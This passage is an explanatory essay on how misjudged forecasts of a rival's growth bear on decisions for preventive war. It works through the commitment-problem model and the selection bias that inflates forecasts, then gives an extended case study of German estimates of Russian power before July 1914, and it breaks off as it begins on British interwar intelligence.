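# Misjudged forecasts of a rival's rise in decisions for and against preventive war

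## How a forecast of a rival's growth can lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The state that expects to lose relative power is called the declining state, and its rival is called the rising state. A declining state may be growing quickly, but more slowly than its rival. The declining state's leaders fear a future defeat or humiliating settlement that may never happen, so their decision whether to attack depends on a forecast of the rival's army, economy or weapons programme some years from now.

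In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy sums up the reasoning behind preventive war as "better now than later" and defines it narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Some writers use the term more broadly, for action against any grave threat to national security, including a loss of prestige. Levy objects that the broader definition groups together wars with different causes. The narrow definition also suits a study of forecasts, because it ties the decision to relative military power, which leaders could estimate and get wrong.

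A pre-emptive attack, unlike a preventive one, rests on the belief that the other side is about to strike. Leaders who pre-empt, in Levy's account, do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders who choose prevention want one soon because they expect worse odds later. The case for pre-emption depends on signs of an attack within hours or days, such as troop movements, while the case for a preventive war concerns the coming years, and much of it is extrapolation.

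Most wars have several causes, and Levy knows of none in which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own. "Preventive war" therefore means a war in which that motive was the main one. A rising state's limited gain can create this motive, even if the state doesn't overtake its rival, when the gain takes it across an important military threshold. The clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons.

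### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so for almost any outcome that fighting might produce, there is a settlement that both sides would have preferred beforehand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls the failure to reach such a settlement the inefficiency puzzle. He recognises two broad explanations. The first is that each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. The second, which explains preventive war, is that the sides may be unable to commit to keeping their promises.

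No court or police force can make states keep their agreements, so a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. A bargain that is acceptable today may therefore not hold, which is known as the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee its future good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

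Powell builds here on a 1995 analysis by James Fearon, who argues that war can follow even when both sides agree on how strong each is and will be, and even if the rising state has no plans for conquest. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, on terms its stronger rival dictates. An accurate forecast can therefore cause a war, and a mistaken one can do so for the same reason. The practical question is how big the mistake has to be to cause one.

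Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emption. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. He also finds it in disputes over sources of strength, such as a mountain pass, where a concession today weakens a state's position in the next round of bargaining. In all these cases the dangerous shifts are large and fast, because when power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time.

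### The condition for war

In a simple model of when a power shift leads to war, a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each period, indefinitely. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* now and *p* − Δ from the next period on, where Δ is the size of the power shift. The winner takes the whole prize for good, but fighting lowers the declining state's income by a share *c* of the prize in every period, whichever side wins. Both states value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now, so an income of 1 per period for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

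If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the entire prize, worth 1. After that the rising state is stronger and sets the terms. It will leave the declining state only as much as that state could get by fighting at the new odds, which is *p* − Δ − *c* per period. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

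1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*) / (1 − δ).

War now is worth more than that offer when

Δ > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*) / δ.

This is Fearon's condition, with the cost of war written as a share of each period's prize.

If δ = 0.8, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, an income of 1 per period for ever is worth 5, and war now is worth (0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2.0 to the declining state. The best peaceful offer is worth 2.6 − 4Δ, which equals the value of war when the shift, Δ, is 0.15. If the true shift will be 0.10, peace can be worth as much as 2.2, so a deal exists. But if the declining state's leaders forecast a shift of 0.20, they value the best peaceful offer at only 1.8 and choose war.

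With the same numbers, the rising state has to give up 0.8 of the first period's prize to match what the declining state expects from war if the shift is 0.10. If the shift is 0.20, it has to give up 1.2, but the whole prize is only 1. It could make up the rest only by promising to give more in later periods than it would then have to, and the declining state has no reason to believe that promise. If war also costs the rising state 0.2, both states would do better under any permanent division that gives the declining state between 0.4 and 0.8 than by fighting. But after a shift of 0.20, the declining state could get only 0.2 per period by force, so the rising state could cut its share to that level.

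So misjudging the odds in a later war by ten percentage points is enough to rule out a settlement that was otherwise possible, even though the rising state has done nothing differently.

The threshold depends heavily on how much leaders care about the future (δ). With δ at 0.5, it rises to 0.60, so only a very large shift in power would justify war. With δ at 0.9, it falls to about 0.07. Levy suggests that elected leaders may have shorter horizons, since they answer for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He also cites evidence that people take larger risks when they face a loss, which could make leaders more willing to fight.

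Who sets the terms once power has shifted matters just as much. In the condition above, the rising state does, and it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, and war destroys a fraction of the whole prize. With the same numbers, the threshold is then about 0.41, and a forecast of 0.20 would mean peace. The figure of 0.15 therefore applies only to the example. Under both sets of assumptions, however, there is a threshold, and leaders use a forecast to judge which side of it they are on because they cannot see the true shift.

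### Why the forecasts that lead to war tend to be too high

If a leader goes to war only when the forecast shift in power exceeds a threshold, the forecasts that lead to war will be too high on average, even if forecasts as a whole are unbiased. In an illustration with invented numbers, the true shift is 0.10, the threshold is 0.15, and estimates are normally distributed around the true shift with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 16% of estimates exceed the threshold, and those estimates average about 0.18, roughly three-quarters more than the true shift.

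With five independent estimates, the chance that at least one crosses the line is about 58%. The illustration assumes that leaders take each estimate at face value and that a single alarming one is enough for war. The five estimates might be annual reviews, any of which could trigger an attack, the views of five agencies in a government where the most worried agency prevails, or the judgements of five neighbours of the rising state, each able to attack alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a general version of the last case, in which several agents can each take a step that affects them all. Each judges the step's value with some random error, and one favourable judgement is enough for the step to be taken. With five agents, the step is more likely than not even when its true value is one standard deviation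 below zero. This result does not depend on selfishness or biased estimates.

If a government averaged its five estimates, the average would cross the line only about 1% of the time. In practice the estimates would not be independent, because agencies share sources and assumptions, and each year's review usually starts from the previous year's. Shared errors lower the 58% towards 16%, but they also make averaging less of a safeguard.

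Economists and decision analysts have described the same effect in other settings. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) covers the case of a single estimate, in which anyone who picks an uncertain option because its estimated value exceeds a threshold will systematically overvalue it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) proves a similar result for choosing the best-looking of several options, and proposes adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods before acting on it. Suppose leaders know that power shifts of this sort average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They should then treat an estimate of 0.20 whose error has the same standard deviation as only 0.15, which is exactly the threshold for war. Leaders who made this correction would fight only on estimates above 0.20, and if the true shift is 0.10, a single estimate exceeds 0.20 about 2% of the time.

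Experimental evidence suggests that people do not make the correction unprompted. The Tuck School of Business's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment by Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova in which people looked at listings of recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and then significantly overestimated its price. Pricing houses is very different from making military estimates, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. In forecasts of a rival's growth, this tendency towards false positives would add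 a bias in judgment to the statistical effect.

The officials answered the survey questions quickly, however, and the study treats the results as a measure of intuition. Findings on finished intelligence are more mixed. The same article cites Mandel and Barnes's analysis of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident. It also cites Miller's review of 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from US National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written assessments of the US intelligence agencies. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

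Selection matters most when the true shift is near or below the threshold. If the true shift were 0.30, nearly every estimate would exceed 0.15, and the forecasts behind the war would be right on average. Conversely, forecasts that persuade leaders to wait tend to be too low. If the true shift were 0.20, one estimate in six would fall below 0.15 and wrongly favor peace. Researchers who study only the wars will therefore find exaggerated forecasts even if the forecasters had no tendency to exaggerate. To find out whether they had one, researchers need to study the decisions to hold back as well.

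### Different ways to be wrong

A forecast of growth is only one of the judgements behind a preventive war, so the war can be a mistake even when the forecast is sound.

Leaders can also misjudge present strength, *p* in the model, which changes the threshold for war. A declining state that believes its chance of winning today is 0.8, when it is really 0.6, will fight over any shift above 0.10 instead of 0.15. Overrating its own army now and overrating the rival's future army both make war more likely, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which error was responsible.

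A trend error is a mistake about how fast, how far or when the rival's power will grow. In the model, Δ represents the pace and extent of growth, and the result of the worked example depended on a trend error. Levy argues that leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise use its present speed as a guide. This inference is natural but risky, because a burst of growth may be temporary. He adds that a shift leaders believe is permanent is more likely to provoke them than one they expect to pass.

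Leaders can correctly forecast the size of a shift but get its date wrong. Suppose a shift of 0.20 is coming, but one period later than they think. The declining state could accept a peaceful offer now and still fight in the next period at the old odds, so waiting would be worth up to 2.6, compared with 2.0 for attacking at once. In the model, attacking is the better choice only in the last period before the shift, so a forecast that the shift will come "soon" is too vague to act on. If the shift comes earlier than leaders expect, a state that waits can lose the chance to fight at the old odds.

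An error about intention concerns what the rival will do with its strength. In the model, the rising state takes everything its new position allows. If it would instead leave the declining state with 0.4 per period rather than 0.2, peace would again be worth up to 2.6, and the war would be a mistake even if the forecast of power was perfect. Fearon's argument shows that preventive war does not require hostile intentions, but they still affect the decision. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger where leaders believe that the rival will use its advantage to start a war or extort concessions.

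Finally, leaders can misjudge the effect of a strike. In the model, the result of a war is permanent, but a real rival may rebuild. Suppose it recovers after two periods and the declining state then falls back to 0.2 per period. War is now worth only 1.36, less than the 1.8 that peace offers even with a shift of 0.20. Levy likewise argues that if the target of a limited strike can restore its capabilities within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. He quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", but he also insists that doing nothing about decline is a gamble.

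These errors can cancel out. A government that exaggerates a rival's growth but underrates its hostility may still reach a sensible decision. The model also treats power as a single number. Levy points out that states have feared different things, from armies in the field to shortages of raw materials, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. The model also assumes that growth simply happens to a state, whereas Monteiro stresses in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that arming is often a choice, which the rising state may try to hide.

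### How war destroys the evidence

A preventive war is meant to change a rival's future, so no one can test the forecast behind it by waiting to see whether it comes true. The war changes the conditions that the forecast assumed. If the rival is weak ten years later, the attack may have weakened it, or its growth may have been about to stall anyway. A rival that is strong by then may have grown as forecast, or the war may have driven it to mobilise as it never would have in peacetime. Supporters and critics of the war can therefore both cite the result as proof that they were right.

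After a preventive war, archives and captured factories can show how strong the rival was when it was attacked and what it planned to build. This is often enough to settle arguments about its strength at the time, as it was for Iraq after 2003. It is weaker evidence of how strong the rival would have become, because programmes run late, budgets change and governments fall, and nobody can observe whether a plan cut short by the war would have stayed on schedule.

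When a declining state decides against preventive war, historians can later compare how much its rival grew with the forecast, allowing for whatever the declining state did in the meantime. But they cannot observe the war that did not happen, so they cannot say with any confidence what losses it would have caused.

Even when leaders do not go to war to stop a rival's growth, a single forecast of that growth is hard to grade. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that if a general gives a 70% chance of victory and loses, the judgement may have been poor or the general may have been unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many such judgements and check whether the 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Decisions for or against preventive war are too few for that, and the estimates behind them seldom included numbers. Chance also affects whether war breaks out. *War Is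 in the Error Term* compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. The forecasts that led to war are the ones that selection is most likely to have inflated, and they are also the ones that later events can test least.

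## German forecasts of Russian power and the decision of July 1914

By the summer of 1914 Germany's military leaders expected Russia to be too strong for them in about three years. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb revolutionary shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's only important ally. A week later the German government promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia came to Serbia's defence, a promise that historians call the blank cheque. By early August the two allies, the Central Powers, were at war with Russia, France and Britain. Historians have argued ever since about whether the forecast was right and how much it influenced the blank cheque.

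The German war plan made the forecast of Russian power urgent. France and Russia had been allies since the early 1890s, and Germany expected to fight both. Its general staff planned to send most of the army west through Belgium, defeat France quickly and then turn east. Moran (2002) explains in *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* that the plan could work only if Russia took a long time to assemble its forces, because Germany would leave its eastern provinces almost undefended. Russia could therefore ruin the plan by assembling more troops sooner, even if its army could not match Germany's in battle.

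### From contempt to alarm

Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05, and a revolution at home shook the Tsar's government. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) traces how European governments rated Russian strength from that defeat until 1914. Much of its evidence comes from *Die Kraft Russlands* (1968), an extensive archival study by the Finnish historian Risto Ropponen. Ropponen found low opinions of Russian strength in Berlin. In 1908 even the British military attaché in St Petersburg remarked on how poorly his German colleague thought of the Russian army.

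This contempt went well beyond what the statistics justified. Russia had about 18% of world power before the war according to one widely used index, which is based on measures such as population, steel and soldiers. Wohlforth suggests that 10% is closer to what people believed at the time, though he concedes that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary.

*Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War*, an article extract published by Roads to the Great War in 2021, follows German opinion through two crises. In 1908–09 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia despite Russian objections, and Berlin assumed that no rational Russian would risk a war over it. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the general staff, wrote to his Austrian counterpart Conrad that such a good opportunity for war was unlikely to return. In 1912 the First Balkan War again raised the possibility of a clash between Russia and Austria-Hungary.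 The German embassy in St Petersburg, the foreign minister, the chancellor, the war minister, the general staff and the Kaiser all thought that Russia was too weak to act.

German intelligence officers had by then been reporting a Russian recovery for two years. Zuber (2025), in *Growing Concern in Germany*, describes their summaries for 1910 and 1911, which said that the Russian army had repaired the damage of 1904–05 and that the economy was beginning rapid industrial growth. The two judgements were compatible because ministers wanted to know whether Russia would fight now, while the intelligence officers were describing its likely future strength.

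As late as October 1913 the Kaiser told the Austrian foreign minister that Russia would give him no worry for six years, which put the danger in 1919. He based this on thin evidence, a Baltic German acquaintance's report that the Tsar, after a war council in March, had thanked God that war was impossible for six years. In May 1914 Moltke was speaking of two or three years, which meant 1916 or 1917. The two men may never have agreed on a date, but between those remarks Russia had reached a railway agreement with France and moved ahead with a large expansion of its army. Even then, most German officials still had a low opinion of Russia's existing army and feared its future strength.

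### A model of slow adjustment and sudden correction

Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, built a model of how such opinions change. They start from a finding in psychology called anchoring: people who have settled on an estimate adjust it too little when new information arrives. In the model, German leaders update their view of each country's power once a year:

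*P*(this year) = (1 − *w*) × *P*(last year) + *w* × *C*(this year).

Here *C* is the country's actual share of the combined capabilities of six European powers, *P* is the share that German leaders believe it has, and *w* is the weight they give to new figures. The weight is 0.5 when Germany's share is rising and 0.1 when it is falling. For other countries, it is 0.1 when their share is falling and 0.02 when it is rising. The ordering is based on research showing that people accept good news more readily than bad and revise their view of themselves more often than their view of others. Tessman and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers are partly a matter of judgement, but report that the results hold under very different weights.

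With these weights, leaders learn very slowly about a rising rival. If Russia's real share rose from 20% to 25% and stayed there, German leaders would still estimate it at 20.9% ten years later.

After a large war or a change of regime, leaders in the model drop their old view and adopt the latest figures. If a state loses to a weaker power, leaders also discount its military spending and manpower by the ratio between the winner's wartime peak and the loser's. They apply the full discount for four years, five-sixths of it in the fifth year, half in the sixth, and none after that. For Russia, the discount is full from 1906 to 1909, partial in 1910 and 1911, and gone from 1912.

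In a made-up example, Russia's true military strength stays at 100, but German leaders discount it by half and put it at 50 until 1909. Their estimate then rises to 58 in 1910, 75 in 1911 and 100 in 1912, so Russian strength seems to double in three years although it has not changed. The real Russian army was also growing, so German leaders would have seen true growth combined with their own late correction. Anyone who extrapolated from the apparent growth rate in 1912 would have forecast too much growth, so an old underestimate of Russia's strength could have led to a trend error.

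Tessman and colleagues tested the model against every reference to national power in a four-volume English selection of German diplomatic documents. For 1904 to 1913 they found 18 remarks about Russian power, of which 13 fitted the model, three were ambiguous and two did not fit. They found 52 about British power, of which 41 fitted and seven were ambiguous. The British result is more persuasive. In the raw figures, Germany overtakes Britain in about 1903–04, but German leaders kept writing of British superiority for years afterwards, and the model puts parity seven or eight years later.

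The test is weaker for Russia, partly because it rests on only 18 remarks, which the three researchers graded themselves. They also chose how long the discount would last. That choice largely determines when perceived Russian power rebounds, so the match with the alarm of 1912 is not independent evidence for the model. Their most striking quotations on Russia's rise date from 1914 and come from earlier historians, including Wohlforth, whose account of Russia's perceived fall and recovery they set out to model. The intelligence summaries don't fit the model well either, because their writers had noticed the recovery by 1910, when the model still applies most of the discount. The model plausibly explains why ministers learned late, but the researchers have not shown that it explains the ministers' forecast.

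### What Berlin counted

Much of the evidence behind the German forecast was public or easy to observe. After its defeat by Japan, the Russian army had two waves of reform, which 1914-1918-online dates to 1905–08 and 1909–12. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, regards the 1910 reorganisation as the best candidate for the start of the pre-war land arms race. Russia adopted a territorial mobilisation system, which let the army reach wartime strength more quickly.

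The same reform also moved most of the peacetime army east, away from the German frontier, and Russia's deployment plan of that year was cautious and defensive. The reformers wanted an army that could operate more efficiently in any direction. Officials in Berlin and Vienna, however, focused on the faster mobilisation. They had more reason for concern two years later, when Russia replaced the cautious plan with one for an immediate invasion of both Germany and Austria-Hungary. That winter Russia also kept about 350,000 conscripts in uniform after their term had ended.

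Weapons and Warfare's *German 1914 Evaluation of Russian Training* describes two German intelligence reports from early 1914. The account is unsigned and cites no documents, so its figures need some caution. According to the February report, Russia's military budget had risen from 351 million roubles in 1903 to 635 million in 1913, and the army had gained six corps. Front-line troops could move on the fifth day of mobilisation and reserve troops on the eighth, as fast as in Germany or France. Only the longer distances still slowed Russia down. A second report, in March, was scathing about the army's quality, describing officers without initiative, exercises with the outcome settled in advance, and artillery batteries that had one chance a year to fire for effect. German officers thus believed that the Russian army was poor in quality but increasingly dangerous because of its size and speed.

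Two projects led German forecasters to look beyond the Russian army of 1914. In December 1913 Russia and France concluded a railway agreement that would allow Russia to carry its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. The Great Programme, a four-year expansion, would make Russia's peacetime army about 40% larger and add artillery. On 4 July 1914 a section of the German general staff completed a paper entitled "The Growing Power of Russia", which Stevenson cites for the Programme. Russia's legislature gave the Programme final approval only on 7 July, so the staff officers were projecting the effects of a law that was about to pass rather than guessing about secret plans.

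German forecasts also covered France and Belgium. France had lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, and the reform would be taking full effect by 1916. Belgium was strengthening the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses that the German war plan required the army to capture at once. Germany was running out of politically easy ways to respond. Spending on battleships and then on soldiers had pushed the central government into deficit, and it had paid for the 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes. Stevenson judges that the Central Powers would have found further increases in arms spending much harder to finance than their rivals would have.

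Germany caused part of this decline itself. Until the winter of 1911–12 it had given the navy priority over the army, and its army laws helped to provoke the French and Russian increases that followed. German leaders largely treated Russia's growth as independent of their own actions, although some of it was a response to them.

### How the forecast reached the men who decided

The forecasts reached the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, mainly through Moltke, who wrote to him about Russia's railways on 15 December 1913 and again on 11 July 1914. In a letter of 9 March 1914, Moltke compared the armies as they then stood. Germany had already carried out most of its 1913 army law, while the French army was temporarily full of raw recruits and lacked both a good modern rifle and enough heavy artillery. Together, the letters gave the chancellor the message that Germany's position was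 fairly good but would not last.

In May Moltke made this argument to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow. Jagow wrote that Moltke expected Russia to finish arming in two or three years, did not know how he would cope after that, and saw "no alternative but to fight a preventive war" while Germany could still come through fairly well. Moltke asked him to steer policy towards an early war. Jagow wrote that he refused, partly because Germany's economic position was improving all the time.

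Two months later Jagow had accepted the forecast, though not the recommendation. On 18 July he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to strike now but would be in a few years, and would then crush Germany with the number of its soldiers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from war if the occasion arose.

Bethmann was already pessimistic about Russia before July 1914. Schools History's *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)* repeats the story that he doubted whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since "in a few years the Russians would be here anyway". On 7 July, two days after the blank cheque, his adviser Kurt Riezler noted in his diary that the chancellor had described secret intelligence as giving a shattering picture. Bethmann thought that Russia's military power was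 growing fast and that the future belonged to Russia. The same entry mentions naval talks between Britain and Russia and the weakness of Austria-Hungary, so the Russian army was not his only fear. Historians have disputed since the 1980s whether Riezler rewrote the July pages after the war.

In early 1918 Bethmann told the politician Conrad Haussmann that the war had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war. He said the generals had told him that Germany could fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. This is the most direct statement of how the forecast influenced the decision, but Bethmann had a reason to share the blame with his generals, and he was speaking more than three years into a war that had gone badly.

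### Whether the forecast drove the decision

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He held that its leaders, under pressure from unrest at home and convinced that Germany's position would worsen, wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Important evidence comes from a meeting on 8 December 1912, where Moltke told the Kaiser that war was inevitable, "and the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months, until the summer of 1914. But another admiral who was there recorded that the meeting had produced almost nothing, and the government did not begin systematic preparations for a war in mid-1914.

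Annika Mombauer's 2001 biography of Moltke supports Fischer's view that the military pressed for war and had real influence. The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further in his contribution to the debate in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. If so, the blank cheque was more a way to bring about that war than a gamble on peace.

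John Vasquez denies that 1914 was a preventive war, and Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) attributes the crisis to decisions made in several capitals, including Belgrade. On this view, German leaders in early July were mainly trying to rescue an ally, and many of them expected Russia to stay out. The Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador on 5 July that Russia was not at all ready for war. Late in the month, when it became clear that Britain might fight, Chancellor Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to go to war. Copeland answers that Bethmann was trying to make Russia look like the aggressor.

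In the 2017 debate, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but argues that this motive does not set it apart, because he finds similar thinking in Russia and France. Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker reply that the similarity is superficial, because French and Russian leaders mobilised pre-emptively, believing that war was days away. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in those countries was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power.

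Levy's position falls between the two camps. He argues that Germany's political leaders preferred a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia while Russia stayed out, but were willing to risk a larger one because they feared Russia's future strength. Moran similarly argues that Germany wanted a confrontation in the Balkans that would break the Franco-Russian alliance, and that it accepted the risk of a continental war because its leaders thought a violent clash was inevitable and preferred that it come early.

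This middle position fits the evidence best, because German leaders could use their estimates of Russia in two ways. If Russia was weak in 1914, it might back down, as it had in 1909. If it did not, its expected strength in 1917 was a reason to fight now. The forecast could therefore affect the decision without making anyone want war, because it made the risk that Russia would fight more acceptable.

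Moltke's record, however, counts against giving the forecast too much weight. He had regretted a lost opportunity in 1909, when he thought Russia feeble, and had called for war "the sooner the better" in 1912, when he reported that Russian rearmament was behind. By 1914 he thought Russia was rising fast, and his advice was the same. But Germany's civilian leaders, who had restrained Austria-Hungary during the Balkan Wars, no longer did. The forecast is one explanation for that change. Others are the murder of the archduke, which gave Germany a cause its public would accept, and the fear that another retreat would finish Austria-Hungary as a great power.

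The motive also shifted during the crisis. When German leaders issued the blank cheque in early July, they were considering how strong Russia would be in several years. By 31 July Russia had ordered a general mobilisation, and the German war plan would fail if it was delayed by many days. From then on German leaders were responding to troop movements that their intelligence services could observe, and their motive was largely pre-emptive. The long-range forecast therefore matters most in explaining the blank cheque.

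### Russia's view of itself

Russian leaders put the turning point at about the same date. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told an aide to the foreign minister that Russia, even with French support, would remain indisputably inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary "until 1917, and perhaps even until 1918". Wohlforth cites the remark from the aide's memoirs, so hindsight may have made it clearer, but it matches the timetable of the railway agreement and Moltke's figure of two or three years.

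Sukhomlinov and Moltke agreed on the date but not on what would follow. Sukhomlinov described the end of Russia's inferiority, which could mean no more than rough equality. Moltke took the same timetable to mean that he could not defend Germany after that date. His war plan explains much of the difference. It relied on beating France before Russian forces arrived, so it would fail well before Russia became the stronger side.

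In July 1914 the Russian war and navy ministers supported a firm policy, and Stevenson finds them even enthusiastic about the possibility of fighting. French staff officers had been growing more confident of a joint victory with Russia since 1911–12. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, finds it puzzling that all the continental great powers regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war, even though a shift in power that gives one side a reason to hurry should give the other a reason to wait. Snyder takes the case as evidence of the limits of bargaining theory, the approach behind the commitment problem.

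Levy disputed the premise the following year in an exchange with Snyder, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015). The evidence on Russia favours him. Sukhomlinov seems to have believed that Russia's chances were already good enough to fight but would be better later. If the Tsar really thanked God that there could be no war for six years, he was not looking for one in the second of those years. France is a harder case because President Poincaré may have feared that a new parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn, which would have given France its own reason to prefer war in 1914.

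If Russia preferred to wait and Germany preferred to hurry, the difference is consistent with bargaining theory. The two governments largely agreed about the military trend, but the commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides expect the same shift in power.

### How the forecast stands up

The German forecast was right about the direction of change in army strength, but much less clearly right about national power as a whole. In the figures that Tessman and colleagues use, Germany's share of the six powers' capabilities was about 28% in 1913, its highest since 1871, while Britain's was at its lowest. The index, which includes steel and population as well as soldiers, gives no sign that a general German decline had begun, though a high share in 1913 did not rule out a later fall.

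Economic historians give little support to the idea that Russia's economy was growing much faster than Germany's. In *Russian National Income, 1885–1913* (1982), Paul Gregory put Russian growth at a little over 3% a year, about half of it from the increase in population. Angus Maddison estimated that the Russian economy grew at about 3.2% a year from 1900 to 1913 and the German economy at about 2.9%. The two economies were nearly the same size in 1913, but Russian output per head was only about two-fifths of the German level. At Maddison's rates, Russia would have gained about 1% on Germany in three years, while the Great Programme was meant to enlarge the Russian army by about 40% over a similar period. The expected shift in power therefore came mainly from the Russian government's spending choices and only slightly from economic growth.

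The pace of Russia's rise is harder to judge. The railway agreement and the Great Programme were commitments with deadlines, so German officers had better evidence than extrapolation alone. But the war cut both short, and Russia's finances gave some reason to doubt that they would have finished on time. The recovery after 1909 had depended on a run of good harvests, and poor harvests had helped cause the lean years before it. Russia could not count on good harvests or calm in the countryside lasting until 1917.

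The forecast also depended on how much Germany could spend, and political difficulty in raising money could easily be mistaken for a physical limit. Stevenson notes that the powers were spending a much smaller share of their national product on arms than they would before 1939. Germany could have spent more if its parties had agreed on taxes. In the spring of 1914 its leaders were considering new railways, eastern fortresses and a larger call-up of conscripts, any of which might have preserved some of Germany's advantage without a war.

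The opening campaigns show how good the Russian army was in 1914. Its troops crossed into East Prussia in force on 17 August, the eighteenth day of their mobilisation. According to Weapons and Warfare, German planners had expected an attack by the twentieth day at the latest, so they had judged Russia's speed well. They had also judged the quality of its army well. At Tannenberg in late August, a smaller German force surrounded a Russian army and took more than 90,000 prisoners. The Russians did much better against Austria-Hungary, overrunning most of Galicia within weeks.

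Russia lost Poland in 1915. In 1916 it inflicted enormous losses on Austria-Hungary, and in March 1917 revolution overthrew the Tsar. That year, when German officers had expected Russia to be at its most dangerous, its army was falling apart. The danger they feared could still have been real, because the army of 1917 had been through nearly three years of fighting, and the war itself did much to bring on the revolution. Economic weakness only partly explains the collapse, since *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) found that the Russian economy held up somewhat better during the war than historians had thought. Manpower and railways were a poor guide to how long the Russian state could sustain a war, and German officers gave less attention to that question.

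Germany's leaders may have misjudged their chances in 1914 more seriously than they misjudged how strong Russia would be by 1917. Their case for an early war assumed that their plan for a quick victory in the west would still work. In September 1914 French and British forces stopped the German army on the Marne, and the plan failed. If it was already likely to fail, Germany went to war to save an opportunity it no longer had. Its leaders could have overrated their chances and chosen war even if they had estimated Russian power accurately.

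The German forecast of Russian power was better supported on what Russia would be able to do than on what it would do. Stevenson concludes that Germany's military advantage had significantly eroded by 1914, and the evidence on the balance of armies supports him. The threat this posed to Germany is less clear. In Moran's view, it would have cost Germany the ability to launch bold offensives and forced it into a more defensive posture, and Berlin could see that no one was seeking war with it. Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis, who introduces the 2017 debate, still finds their fears of a rearmed Russia not unreasonable. Russia's war plan had included an invasion of Germany since 1912, but having that plan did not mean Russia had decided to start a war.

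Two earlier cases in Stevenson's study show that such fears did not always match the real trend or lead to war. In 1870 the elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff of 1914, wanted to fight France before it enlarged and modernised its army. Prussia was not in fact losing its advantage. French legislators had weakened their government's reform, and the Germans outnumbered the French by two to one in the opening battles. In 1887 the elder Moltke urged a preventive war on Russia, which was massively reinforcing its garrison in Poland. Chancellor Bismarck overruled him with the emperor's support, and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. The general staff was also losing faith in a quick victory over either Russia or France, which helped Bismarck prevail. Russia's military spending kept growing through the 1890s, as a pessimist would have predicted, but much of the increase went to Asia.

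## British, German and Japanese forecasts, 1933–1941

In 1914 Germany's leaders believed their country was in decline, but twenty years later it was rising. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. Britain and France could have used force while those limits held, or when Hitler openly broke them in 1935 and 1936, but they went to war only after he invaded Poland in September 1939. In June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and that December Japan attacked the United States.

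British officials at first underestimated the pace of German rearmament and later overestimated the harm it could do to Britain. German officers underestimated the Soviet Union. The Japanese navy forecast the growth of American sea power fairly accurately, and Japan went to war partly because of that forecast.

### British estimates of the German air force

British ministers worried about aircraft more than tanks or ships, because they expected the next war to begin with the bombing of London. Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, divides British intelligence on Nazi Germany into four phases. German secrecy hampered the work until 1935, and a short period of optimism followed. Estimates were deeply pessimistic from autumn 1936 to autumn 1938, and in the last year before the war officials regained a confidence that Wark considers misplaced.

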